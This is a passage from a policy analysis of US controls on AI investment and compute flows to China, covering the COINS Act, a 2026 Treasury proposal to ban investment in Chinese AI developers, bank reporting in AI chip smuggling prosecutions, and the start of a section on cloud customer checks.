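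State funds can supply plentiful replacement capital but still leave a company exposed to local politics. StepFun's investors include funds owned by Shanghai's city and district governments, and this heavy state backing was one reason it gave up its offshore structure, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (2026). In November 2026 China's anti-corruption agency began investigating Shanghai's Communist Party chief, who had promoted AI investment. StepFun and Infinigence, a company that supplies computing power to AI developers, then halted their plans to list in Hong Kong, as Business Standard's *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall* reports.

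Supporters of the controls reply that American investors provide help as well as money. A city fund probably cannot introduce a start-up to American customers or recruit engineers in California. This is plausible for a company such as Manus, which sold to users around the world, but DeepSeek built leading models without American venture capital. Nobody appears to have measured how much an American backer's help speeds up AI development. By this argument, European and Japanese investors also matter more, since an experienced venture firm in London or Tokyo can provide much of the same help.

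Allied governments could close that route by adopting similar rules. The G7 leaders agreed in 2023 that measures on outbound investment could be important, and the EU and the United States agreed in August 2025 to cooperate on screening inbound and outbound investment, according to the German Marshall Fund. Part 850 offers an incentive, because the Treasury can exempt certain deals involving countries with adequate outbound controls. But the allies have so far mostly issued statements and collected data. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, sees a gap in the EU's defences but hopes the review will show how big the problem is, "if a problem at all". Even if all the allies agreed, Chinese state funds and Gulf investors could still invest.

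The replacement argument is even stronger for compute, because the largest Chinese developers seem to lack chips more than money. A training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $950 million at the October rental price. That is less than 2 per cent of Alibaba's three-year spending plan for computing, yet the largest Chinese runs used only about one twenty-fifth as many operations as Grok 4's.

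## The 2026 proposal to drop the compute thresholds

On 22 October 2026 the US Treasury proposed to ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI, regardless of how much compute they use or what their systems are for. The ban would replace the thresholds of 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations in Part 850, and investors would no longer file notices of AI deals. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026, and Part 850 stays in force until a final rule replaces it.

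### The COINS Act

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Until then, the outbound programme rested on an executive order issued under emergency powers, which a later president could have revoked alone. According to the law firm Steptoe, the act gives the programme its own basis in statute but leaves the executive branch a lot of freedom over the details.

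The act kept most of the existing scheme. Covington (2025), another law firm, considers the act's definition of a covered transaction essentially identical to the one in Part 850. According to Egan and colleagues, the exceptions, the penalties and the president's power to exempt activities in the national interest also largely carry over. Congress authorised the Treasury to amend or replace Part 850 and gave it 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to issue new regulations.

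The act extends the programme from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. It also names Venezuela, but only under Nicolás Maduro, as Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) points out. The Treasury now holds that Maduro's government no longer exists and that Venezuela therefore falls outside the definition. Sanctions already block most American investment in the other four countries, so the longer list changes little in practice.

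Congress also added hypersonic systems, which fly at five times the speed of sound or faster, and high-performance computing to the existing list of semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. Part 850 already covers some high-performance computing, because it bans investment in Chinese businesses that develop or install certain supercomputers. The Treasury can add further technologies after consulting congressional committees and inviting public comment, according to its press release, *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). It has used this power to propose restrictions on biotechnology.

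For AI, the act lets the Treasury set technical parameters for both banned and notifiable investments, and does not require a flat ban. National Law Review (2026) stresses that the proposal to drop the compute thresholds was the Treasury's own choice.

### One rule for every AI developer

The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 26 October (91 Fed. Reg. 67396). It would create a new Part 851, and Part 850 would continue to govern earlier deals. Holland & Knight explain that the new rule would ban buying unlisted shares in a Chinese company that develops any AI system.

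#### The "super intelligence" label

The draft refers to AI systems as "SI systems", short for "super intelligence". Researchers normally use that term for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but here it is only a new name for AI. Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to use it in official documents. Trump had argued that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order's text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing statutory definition of AI but gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one.

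The Treasury's definition is close to the one in Part 850, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) notes that the draft adds content-generating systems and a list of examples, which includes robots, autonomous vehicles and "agent harnesses", the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in several steps. The definition would seem to cover both frontier models and spam filters that learn from examples.

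#### Who develops AI

A company would count as a developer if it "enhances or extends the capability" of someone else's model, for example by building an agent on top of it. High-level oversight, strategic planning and work done through affiliates would also count. A holding company that steers a subsidiary's AI work could therefore be a developer even if it employs no engineers.

These definitions would settle two questions that Part 850 leaves open. The first is whether a company becomes a developer by building an agent largely on other companies' models, as Manus did. Under the proposal, that would be enough. The second is whether the compute used to train an original model counts towards a fine-tuned version, which would no longer matter once the compute thresholds were dropped.

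Holland & Knight identify only one express exemption. A company may use another company's off-the-shelf system strictly for internal, non-commercial purposes, and may customise or fine-tune it as long as it does not sell or license the result. The exemption does not cover models that a company builds itself. A Chinese supermarket chain could therefore fine-tune a bought model to forecast its own sales without becoming a developer, but might become one by training a much simpler forecasting model from scratch.

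| Activity of the unlisted Chinese company | Part 850 | Proposed Part 851 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a general model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Ban | Ban |
| Trains a general model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations | Notice | Ban |
| Develops AI to control surgical robots | Notice | Ban |
| Sells an agent built on another company's model | Depends on the agent's use and on how the investor counts compute | Ban |
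| Trains a small model to recognise crop diseases | Outside | Ban |
| Trains a small model to forecast its own sales | Outside | Probably a ban |
| Uses another company's chatbot to serve customers | Outside | Unclear, because the use is not internal |
| Fine-tunes a bought model for its own staff | Usually outside | Outside |

#### Who counts as Chinese

The proposal keeps the 50 per cent ownership test and adds one based on control. A company would also be covered if a Chinese person or the Chinese government could direct its management or policies even with a small shareholding, for instance through a contract. A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) observes that the control test has no bright line. The Treasury defended the ownership test in 2024 because it gave investors a bright line.

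A company's principal place of business would include where it carries out its main activities as well as its headquarters. The rule could therefore cover a start-up with an office in California and most of its operations in Shenzhen, or an offshore company whose managers work mainly in China. This would make it harder for a founder to escape the rule by registering a company abroad while keeping the work in China.

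### The Treasury's reasons

The Treasury explains that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". It argues that AI has improved a great deal over the past two years by means other than more training compute, and that end uses have become harder to isolate.

DeepSeek's R1, which gained much from a little reinforcement learning, supports the first point. The second is plausible because one general model can write advertisements and analyse surveillance reports. AI companies disagree about whether any single number could serve as a limit. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that how well a model predicts text largely describes its abilities, while Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, finds three drawbacks in using that measure as a limit.

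However, the Treasury's argument does not fully support dropping the compute thresholds. Even if no single measure is sufficient, several together might be. China's draft export controls combine three tests, so a developer cannot avoid the controls just by keeping its training compute low.

Recognising a model that is plainly not advanced is also much easier than picking out the most advanced ones. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of farm records. By the parameter formula, this takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a little over four hours on one H100, and costs about $11 at the October rental price. A floor of 10²¹ operations would exclude the start-up but still cover a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from a stronger one using 4 × 10²² operations. The floor would have to count the compute used to train any model a company builds on, or it would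 exclude agents such as Manus.

The best reply is that companies can change what they work on. A start-up that drops farm software and begins to work for the army keeps the advice and contacts it got from its investor, and Part 850 doesn't require the investor to report the change. If the Treasury is right that American investors bring more than money, it makes some sense to keep them away from companies that could easily move into dangerous work. But the same reasoning would apply to almost any company with good software engineers, and the proposal would not restrict investment in all of them.

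### Memory, interconnects and chipmaking

The Treasury's proposal would still use some numerical limits. It would keep the supercomputer ban, with its limits on speed and size, and add a new limit for high-bandwidth memory.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked chips that sit next to a processor and feed it data. Without it, AI chips would spend much of their time waiting for data. The proposal would ban investment in companies that develop or produce memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, the limit that American export controls already use. Bandwidth density is the amount of data a stack can transfer each second, divided by its area. The five stacks in an H100 together transfer about 3,350 gigabytes per second, or 670 each. Each stack covers roughly 120 square millimetres, so its density is about 5.6, nearly three times the limit.

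An investor can look this figure up on a data sheet or ask an engineer to measure it. Training compute is harder to check because it describes a company's past activity, and the evidence is in the company's own records. This difference explains fairly well why a threshold can work for memory but fail for models.

Investment in companies that make high-bandwidth, low-latency interconnects for high-performance computing would become notifiable. Interconnects carry data between the chips in a cluster. Unlike the cluster threshold that the Treasury postponed in 2024, the new clause would apply to makers of the networking equipment. It would not cover a company that only buys the equipment to build a cluster, although the supercomputer ban might.

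Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) adds that the ban on investment in lithography would extend to deep ultraviolet equipment, which prints circuit patterns on chips. Chinese factories rely on this equipment because export controls keep more advanced lithography machines out of China.

The largest Chinese developers seem to lack chips more than money, so the hardware clauses affect compute more directly than the AI ban does. The effect of those clauses depends on whether Chinese chip and memory makers need American capital, and many have other sources. China's third national semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

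### Money the ban would not stop

The exception for listed shares would remain, so National Law Review expects the wider bans to fall most heavily on private deals, venture capital and investments made shortly before a company goes public. This works against any aim of limiting compute, because an American pension fund could still buy shares in Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax, which are all listed, while an American venture fund could not invest in the start-up with the $11 model.

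National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists bank lending and underwriting among the new exceptions. A developer could therefore still borrow money for chips, as it can under Part 850. Cloud computing sales would also remain outside the rule.

A further exception covers deals that total no more than $50,000 over the preceding 12 months, according to Kelley Drye's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Rule On U.S. Outbound Investment* (2026). An investor who put $40,000 into a Chinese chip designer in January and another $40,000 in June would exceed the limit with the second payment. The exception applies only to notifiable deals, so it would not cover investments in AI. Under the proposal, Amidi's fund could not have bought its stake in the robotics developer Noematrix.

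The new rule would not apply retroactively and would exempt binding commitments that investors made before it took effect. A fund that already owns part of a Chinese AI start-up could keep its shares but could not buy more in the next round, so its percentage would shrink as others invested. If Part 850 allows a deal, funds therefore have a reason to complete it before the new rule takes effect.

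The proposal would further restrict Americans who work for foreign investors. They may not direct a prohibited deal, so an American partner at a London venture fund would have to stay out of every private Chinese AI investment the fund considered. The proposal would also extend this provision to notifiable deals, and Akin expects this to create new filing duties for these employees.

### Feedback, tips and a possible database

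The COINS Act directs the Treasury to let people ask in confidence whether a proposed investment is prohibited, as Latham & Watkins note. Part 850 has no such procedure. Under the Treasury's version, only a party with a direct financial interest can ask, and only about an actual planned deal whose main terms are already in a binding document. The Treasury may decline to answer, and its feedback would not bind the department or a court.

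A venture fund would therefore have to sign a contract before asking whether it was allowed to complete the deal. It could make completion depend on a favourable answer, but a start-up with another investor waiting might not agree to the delay. The procedure would be most useful for large, slow transactions with lawyers on both sides, and less useful to a small investor who wants to know whether a company becomes an AI developer by adding a chatbot to its app.

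The proposal would also let the public submit confidential evidence that a foreign company works on a restricted technology. The Treasury mentions a public database of covered companies as a possibility, but does not plan to publish one for now. It refused to publish a list in 2024, partly out of worry that investors would assume any missing company was safe. A flat ban makes that problem worse, because a complete database would need an entry for nearly every Chinese company with an AI product.

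Officials would have a less public way to share information with investors. When judging whether an investor made a reasonable inquiry, they would consider whether the investor took account of information from the Treasury, including any assessment that the target may work on a restricted technology. An investor that had received such a warning could not easily claim ignorance later.

### Simplicity against information

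The flat ban would be simpler for deals with companies that obviously develop AI. An investor would not need to estimate training compute or work out what a model is for. Developers could not stay eligible for American money by keeping their training compute just below a threshold, and the Treasury would not have to keep revising the thresholds.

Dropping the thresholds may not reduce the number of borderline cases. Coverage would depend mainly on whether a company develops AI or only uses it, instead of on the amount of compute, and National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule* lists that distinction as an open question. Only a few Chinese companies have trained models with near 10²⁵ operations, but a great many add some AI to their products. Investors will probably decline most doubtful deals, which makes the ban easy to follow but also stops deals the Treasury may have had no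 reason to oppose.

The rule would also no longer depend on training compute. A Chinese developer that wants American venture capital now has a reason, though perhaps a weak one, to keep its training runs below the ban threshold. The proposal would treat a company with one small model the same as a company planning a run of 10²⁶ operations, so neither could gain anything by using less compute.

A flat ban would also reduce the information officials get from notices, of which investors filed about 100 in 21 months. Officials would learn about private AI deals mainly from tips, requests for feedback, their own monitoring and investors who discover after completion that a deal was covered. These sources can uncover violations, but they don't regularly show which kinds of AI company attract American money.

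Ending the notices would lose some information, but not much, because they do not show what a company later does with its compute. The Treasury estimates that each notice takes 50 to 90 hours, so ending all of them, including those for semiconductors, would save investors only about 3,000 to 5,000 hours a year. That saving is too small to justify the ban, so the case for it has to rest on the harm it prevents.

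A compromise would ban investment in the most worrying developers, identified by several tests together, and require notice of every other private AI deal. Investors would still need to decide whether a company develops AI, but a mistake in a borderline case would usually mean a missed or unnecessary notice rather than an illegal investment. The Treasury would receive far more information, which it could use to decide whether a wider ban was worthwhile. The drawbacks are that paperwork would increase and some investments in capable developers would go ahead while officials were still learning about them.

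### Reactions and the remaining timetable

The Treasury "particularly welcomes feedback" on the AI ban and on alternatives that would achieve the same aim, so it could still change the proposal. National Law Review expects the flat ban to attract substantial comment. Holland & Knight thinks the ban would probably cover most China-based companies with an AI-enabled product. *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* questions whether a broad definition removes guesswork, and advises investors to consult a lawyer.

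In its 2024 comments on Part 850, the US-China Business Council urged the government to show restraint in expanding the rules, to consult companies as thoroughly as it had the first time, and to apply any expansion only to future deals. The proposal meets the last of these requests. Companies have 42 days from publication to comment on the draft, which also restricts much of China's pharmaceutical industry.

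The administration may extend its restrictions from investors to customers. Holland & Knight cite a Reuters report of 18 November that the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. Such a rule would not ban the models, but it could reduce Chinese developers' US revenue, which Part 850 does not regulate.

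The statutory deadline for the Treasury's final rule is 13 March 2027, about three months after comments close. The Treasury will set the effective date in that rule.

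## Bank reporting and the chip smuggling cases, 2022 to 2026

American export controls bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. Some Chinese buyers pay intermediaries to smuggle the chips, and the money usually passes through banks. Since 2022, FinCEN and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, have asked American banks to look for such payments and report them. Court cases since 2025 show that bank records can help prove smuggling. There is little public evidence that a bank's report has led investigators to an AI chip smuggler they did not already know about.

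### What a bank sees when someone buys chips

Banks make international payments by sending each other standard messages, often over the SWIFT network. A message names the payer, the payee and their banks, and gives the account numbers, amount, currency and date. For transfers of $3,000 or more, American banks must pass on the payer's name, address and account number. The payer can add a note of up to 140 characters, but it often contains only an invoice number. A $7 million payment for AI servers can therefore look like one for machine tools.

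Banks see more if the buyer uses a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the seller once the seller presents certain documents. These usually include an invoice and proof of shipment. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the US Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert* adds that banks providing this finance may also see export documents and end-use certificates, in which a buyer states who will use the goods and for what. Bank staff check that the documents match the terms of the credit, but they do not inspect the goods. Most international trade doesn't involve a letter of credit. The seller ships the goods and the buyer pays the invoice by ordinary transfer.

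| Information | Ordinary payment message | Letter of credit documents |
|---|---|---|
| Payer, payee, amount and date | Yes | Yes |
| Item | Only if the payer mentions it | Usually, in the seller's words |
| Quantity | Rarely | Usually |
| Serial numbers | No | Sometimes |
| Delivery address | No | Usually |
| End user | No | Sometimes, as stated by the buyer |
| What the chips will compute | No | No |

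Even a complete set of documents contains only what the buyer and seller wrote, so if a smuggler lies to the manufacturer about the end user, the bank receives the same false information.

### From an automated alert to an investigator

A bank's software compares payments with the customer's past behaviour and with rules the bank has chosen. It might produce an alert when a small company that normally handles $50,000 a month receives $5 million from abroad. An analyst reviews each alert and closes most of them as harmless. If the payment still looks odd, the bank's investigators gather documents, perhaps ask the customer for an explanation, and decide whether to file a suspicious activity report.

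FinCEN explains that a bank must report transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve illegal activity, aim to evade reporting rules or lack any apparent lawful purpose. The bank generally has 30 days to file after detecting the facts that call for a report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The report names the people and accounts involved and describes in prose why the activity looks suspicious. The bank may not tell the customer that it has filed a report.

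The report then goes into a FinCEN database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search. An agent already interested in a company may search its name and find reports from several banks. The agent can then ask those banks for the supporting documents, which they must keep for five years. FinCEN's analysts also look for patterns and send studies to investigators. They sent about 540 studies in fiscal 2025.

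A report does not block the payment, so the seller may have shipped the chips by the time an investigator reads it.

### What the agencies have asked banks to look for

The first joint alert, in June 2022, concerned Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February. It listed 22 red flags, and a supplement followed in May 2023. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice*, banks responded with reports covering nearly $1 billion, which gave export control agents new leads and helped officials add companies to the Entity List.

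This is good evidence that bank reports can start export investigations, but Russia is an easier case than China. The controls on Russia cover nearly all chips, including foreign-made ones, so a bank can suspect almost any electronics payment connected to Russia. The controls on China cover only chips above certain technical limits. American companies legally sell China many other electronic goods, and a payment message does not include a chip's specifications.

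In November 2023 the two agencies extended the effort to the rest of the world with a joint notice, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023). It lists 13 red flags, including:

- a customer that refuses to say who will use the goods;
- goods that do not fit the buyer's line of business;
- a final recipient that appears to be a mail centre, trading company or logistics company;
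- a price far above the market rate;
- a last-minute change that routes a payment through a different country.

A payment from China is not a red flag by itself, which is sensible given the volume of ordinary trade. The notice warns that no single financial sign necessarily indicates wrongdoing. It also calls for banks to examine any descriptions of goods they have, and it lists AI chips and GPUs among the technologies to watch for.

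#### The duty of a bank that knows

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) explained banks' legal exposure in guidance issued in October 2024. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from financing or otherwise servicing goods subject to American export controls while knowing that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. The rule applies to both American and foreign banks. A bank that knows a payment would finance smuggled chips must therefore refuse it, and filing a suspicious activity report is not enough.

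As under Part 850, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it if a bank deliberately avoids the facts. The bureau considers four red flags serious enough that a single one may establish knowledge:

- a refusal to give details of end users or owners;
- a name that matches or resembles one on a restricted list;
- an address shared with a company on certain lists, or one that officials have linked to smuggling;
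- a last-minute change in the route of a payment previously due from a country of concern.

The bureau accepts that exporters generally know more about the goods than banks do, so it does not expect banks to check every payment for red flags before processing it. If a bank processes a payment for servers and later learns that the buyer shares an address with a company on the Entity List, the bureau expects it to investigate and, if it can't find an innocent explanation, refuse further business with the parties involved. The bureau expects banks to check names before payment only for cross-border transfers likely to involve exports, and only against the most serious lists.

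After a bank files a suspicious activity report, the bureau may send it information that establishes a violation, and the bank must then stop servicing the goods. A report can therefore sometimes lead to a blocked payment, though usually a later payment than the one that prompted it.

Davis Polk's *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* describes the guidance as implying a significant expansion of banks' duties without any new regulation. General Prohibition 10 already existed, but the guidance makes it harder for a bank to argue that export controls concern only its customers.

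#### No alert specific to AI chips

Officials have described the signs of AI chip smuggling in much more detail for exporters than for banks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued on 13 May 2025, lists 11 red flags for companies that sell the chips. One is a customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began. Another is a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough electricity, cooling and space to run them. The bureau also recommends site visits and extra scrutiny of data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 7,000 H100s.

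A bank could use some of this advice, because it normally knows when a customer was founded and what business the customer claims to be in. A bank that finances a data centre will also know how much power the building has, but a bank that only processes payments has no reason to learn where the servers will go.

FinCEN has issued no equivalent alert for banks. Its alerts that autumn covered scam centres, an Iran-linked payment network and transfers directed by foreign agents. FinCEN's alerts normally include a key term that banks put in related reports so that investigators can find them. Its list of these terms, last updated in July 2026, includes terms for fraud against child nutrition programmes in Minnesota and human trafficking during the World Cup, but none specific to AI chips. A bank that suspects chip smuggling should use the general term from 2023, "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT", which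 also covers aircraft parts and laboratory equipment.

Officials therefore cannot count reports about AI chips by key term and must search banks' written descriptions instead. The vocabulary has also become less consistent. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) refers to GPUs for "Super Intelligence (SI) applications", in line with the president's order, while most bank employees presumably still write "AI".

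A specific alert would take little effort to produce, because much of the content is already in the 2025 guidance. It could give banks a key term and the names of the main makers and distributors of AI servers. A bank could then use the payee's name as a rough clue to what the customer is buying.

### The prosecutions

Six American cases show a range of methods and amounts. The figures below are allegations except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

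| Case | Goods and value | Payments or purchasers described | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Money from China and Hong Kong, including one payment of $1 million | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | More than 7,000 H100s and H200s, about $160 million | Over $50 million from China | Owner and company pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
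| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s sent; 10 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | $3.89 million from China | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Super Micro associates | $2.5 billion of servers bought in 2024 and 2025 | Orders through a Southeast Asian company | Three people charged, March 2026; one pleaded guilty in October |
| Orders in the name of Thai companies | 750 servers, about $170 million | Thai companies named as the purchasers | Three people charged, March 2026 |
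| Earthmade, California | Servers worth over $300 million | Over $176 million from two Malaysian companies | Owner charged, October 2026 |

#### American companies with Chinese money

Alan Hao Hsu used his company Hao Global to buy chips from the computer maker Lenovo. The US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and that more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. The department announced the investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) points out that President Trump said on the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

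Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork, and the court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Lenovo's bank would have seen one American company paying another. Hao Global's bank was much better placed to detect the smuggling, because it could compare the money arriving from China with the payments going to Lenovo.

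At the speed assumed earlier for the H100, 7,000 of these chips could perform 10²⁵ operations, Part 850's ban threshold, in about 41 days. One small Texas company therefore handled enough chips to matter for compute governance.

Janford Realtor, a Florida company, bought chips from Bitworks, an AI hardware distributor in Alabama. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* reports that the group received $3.89 million from China. A real estate company paying an AI hardware distributor closely fits one of the 2023 red flags, because the goods have nothing to do with the buyer's supposed business, a mismatch that a bank employee could notice from the two companies' names alone.

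The ALX Solutions case shows why it helps to compare payment records with shipping records. Prosecutors said that the company shipped goods to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but did not appear to receive any payment from them. The money came from companies in China and Hong Kong. ALX's bank could see only who paid, and customs officials could see only who supposedly received the goods.

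#### Payments through third countries

Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, allegedly sent servers to China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. According to Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. A bank might well ask why a shipping company was paying for servers, but it would not have learned from the payments that the servers were going to China.

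The indictment gives the example of 27 servers that Lui ordered for $7.614 million, or $282,000 each. The evidence that they went to China is an email to a Malaysian official that allegedly confirmed a Chinese buyer had received them.

In another case, prosecutors say three people ordered servers from a California company in the names of Thai companies. The US Department of Justice says the order was for 750 servers, 600 of which contained a chip that needed an export licence. A bank could not have distinguished those 600 from the other 150 by looking at the payment alone.

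#### The Super Micro case

By far the largest case involves three people associated with the major American server maker Super Micro: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China* describes how a Southeast Asian company allegedly ordered servers and sent them on to China with false documents. Chang was still at large when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

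The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the alleged front company provided one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025. To a bank, a customer of that size would look like an important regional client. Software that flags unusual payments is also poorly suited to catching a buyer that repeatedly places huge orders, because those orders become normal. Physical checks also failed for a time, and prosecutors say the defendants used dummy servers to deceive inspectors, including a Commerce Department officer.

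The case also shows how slow bank reporting is. Servers worth about $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. A bank that became suspicious on the first day could have met the 30-day filing deadline and still reported too late to affect any of those shipments.

### Discovery and proof

Payments can reveal a smuggler whom nobody suspected, or they can provide evidence against someone already under investigation. All the payment evidence made public in these cases fits the second use. Wires from China helped show who was funding Hsu's purchases, and they underlie the money laundering charges in Florida. Prosecutors in the Earthmade case also used payments to support a laundering charge.

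The origins of most of the investigations are not public. Prosecutors do not appear to have credited a bank report in any of them, but this is weak evidence that such reports played no part, because the law forbids officials from disclosing suspicious activity reports except for official purposes. If a bank had reported Hao Global before anyone else noticed it, prosecutors would probably state in court papers only that agents had reviewed its accounts.

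Statistics on tax investigations give a rough idea of how often bank reports start a case rather than support one. FinCEN reports that 11.7 per cent of the investigations opened by the tax authority's criminal branch in fiscal 2025 began with a report filed under the bank secrecy laws, usually a suspicious activity report. In 88.6 per cent of the investigations opened, the main subject was linked to at least one report filed under those laws. The second figure includes routine reports of cash transactions above $10,000, so it is less impressive than it looks. Even so, the reports clearly supported many more cases than they started.

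The share of cases that begin with a bank report may be lower for chip smuggling than for tax and laundering offences. Those offences consist largely of moving or hiding money, whereas a smuggler's payment to a server maker can be ordinary. FinCEN also publishes figures for five FBI programmes, including terrorism and public corruption, but none covers export controls. A figure for export cases would not reveal any individual report, and it would help determine whether bank screening finds smugglers or mainly helps convict them.

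### How much smuggling the cases represent

Estimates of total smuggling are very uncertain. In a June 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported the following month that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

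The prosecutions suggest that the lowest estimate is too low. At Lui's price of $282,000 per server, with the usual eight chips in each, $300 million buys about 8,500 chips and $2.5 billion buys about 71,000. The total for 2024 would be lower because some of the purchases were made in 2023 or 2025 and servers with newer chips cost more. But if the allegations are true, the two cases together probably involved more than 10,000 chips that year.

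The six cases add up to a little over $3.1 billion. Hsu paid about $23,000 per chip, so the middle estimate of 140,000 chips would have cost about $3.2 billion in 2024 alone. The similarity of these figures doesn't show that prosecutors have caught nearly everyone, because the cases cover about three years and not all of the goods reached China. About four-fifths of the total comes from the Super Micro case, and before March 2026 the American cases added up to only a few hundred million dollars. The total therefore depends as much on which investigations have finished as on how much smuggling there is.

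*AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by the British research institute BISI, describes the cases as signs of an organised and adaptable network. The cases show repeated use of intermediaries and false documents, but not that the different groups worked together.

### False alarms, volume and privacy

Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, or about 13,000 a day. Depository institutions, mainly banks, filed 2.8 million of them. According to EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026), FinCEN says that these reports can include lawful activity and do not establish that anyone committed a crime.

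Smugglers are rare among business customers, so even a good screening rule mostly flags innocent customers. Suppose that 10,000 American companies buy AI servers and 20 of them are smugglers. A rule that flags 80 per cent of the smugglers and 2 per cent of the others would flag 16 smugglers and about 200 honest companies, which investigators could handle. But if banks cannot tell who is buying AI servers, they have to apply the rule to all their business customers. Among five million companies, it would flag about 100,000 honest ones to find the same 16 smugglers. The strongest reason to give banks a list of server sellers is that they could then apply the rule only to companies that buy from those sellers, although smugglers who buy from small resellers would still escape.

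False alarms also harm customers. A bank that can't resolve its doubts may close the account, and the customer may never learn the real reason. Companies with legitimate business in China are especially exposed because their payments resemble those in the smuggling cases in some ways. Licensed chip sales make false alarms harder to avoid, since the same payment can be legal or illegal depending on whether the seller has a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security will not confirm a licence to a bank, so the bank has to ask its customer for a copy. In *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, Morrison Foerster expects more licensed trade to require more enforcement staff.

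Bank reporting also reduces privacy, because hundreds of agencies can search reports about people who have not been charged with a crime. Authorised users and connected systems searched FinCEN's data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. Collecting more payment data would not necessarily help detect chip smuggling. In 2026 FinCEN withdrew a plan to greatly lower the $3,000 threshold for requiring identifying information on cross-border transfers, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports. A single H100 costs far more than $3,000, so the plan would have added very little information about chip purchases.

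In August 2026 FinCEN permanently ended the requirement for American companies to report their real owners to the government, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). This spared millions of companies paperwork, but investigators must now rely on banks and other sources to learn who is behind a new American company that buys AI servers. That November, a CBS investigation found that advanced Nvidia chips had gone to Chinese-owned companies in the United States, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Some of those companies had then sold or leased chips to businesses in Southeast Asia. A company that leases out chips is much better placed than a bank to know who is using them.

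## Customer checks by cloud providers, 2021 to 2026

A Chinese developer that cannot legally import Nvidia's best chips can rent them in another country and use them over the internet. This involves no shipment to China, and Part 850 does not apply because the developer pays rent instead of selling shares. Since 2021, American officials have tried several times to require checks on who is renting. The plan to check the foreign customers of American cloud companies never took effect, but since November 2026 an export rule has required checks on the customers of data centres abroad.

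### Why renting escaped the export controls

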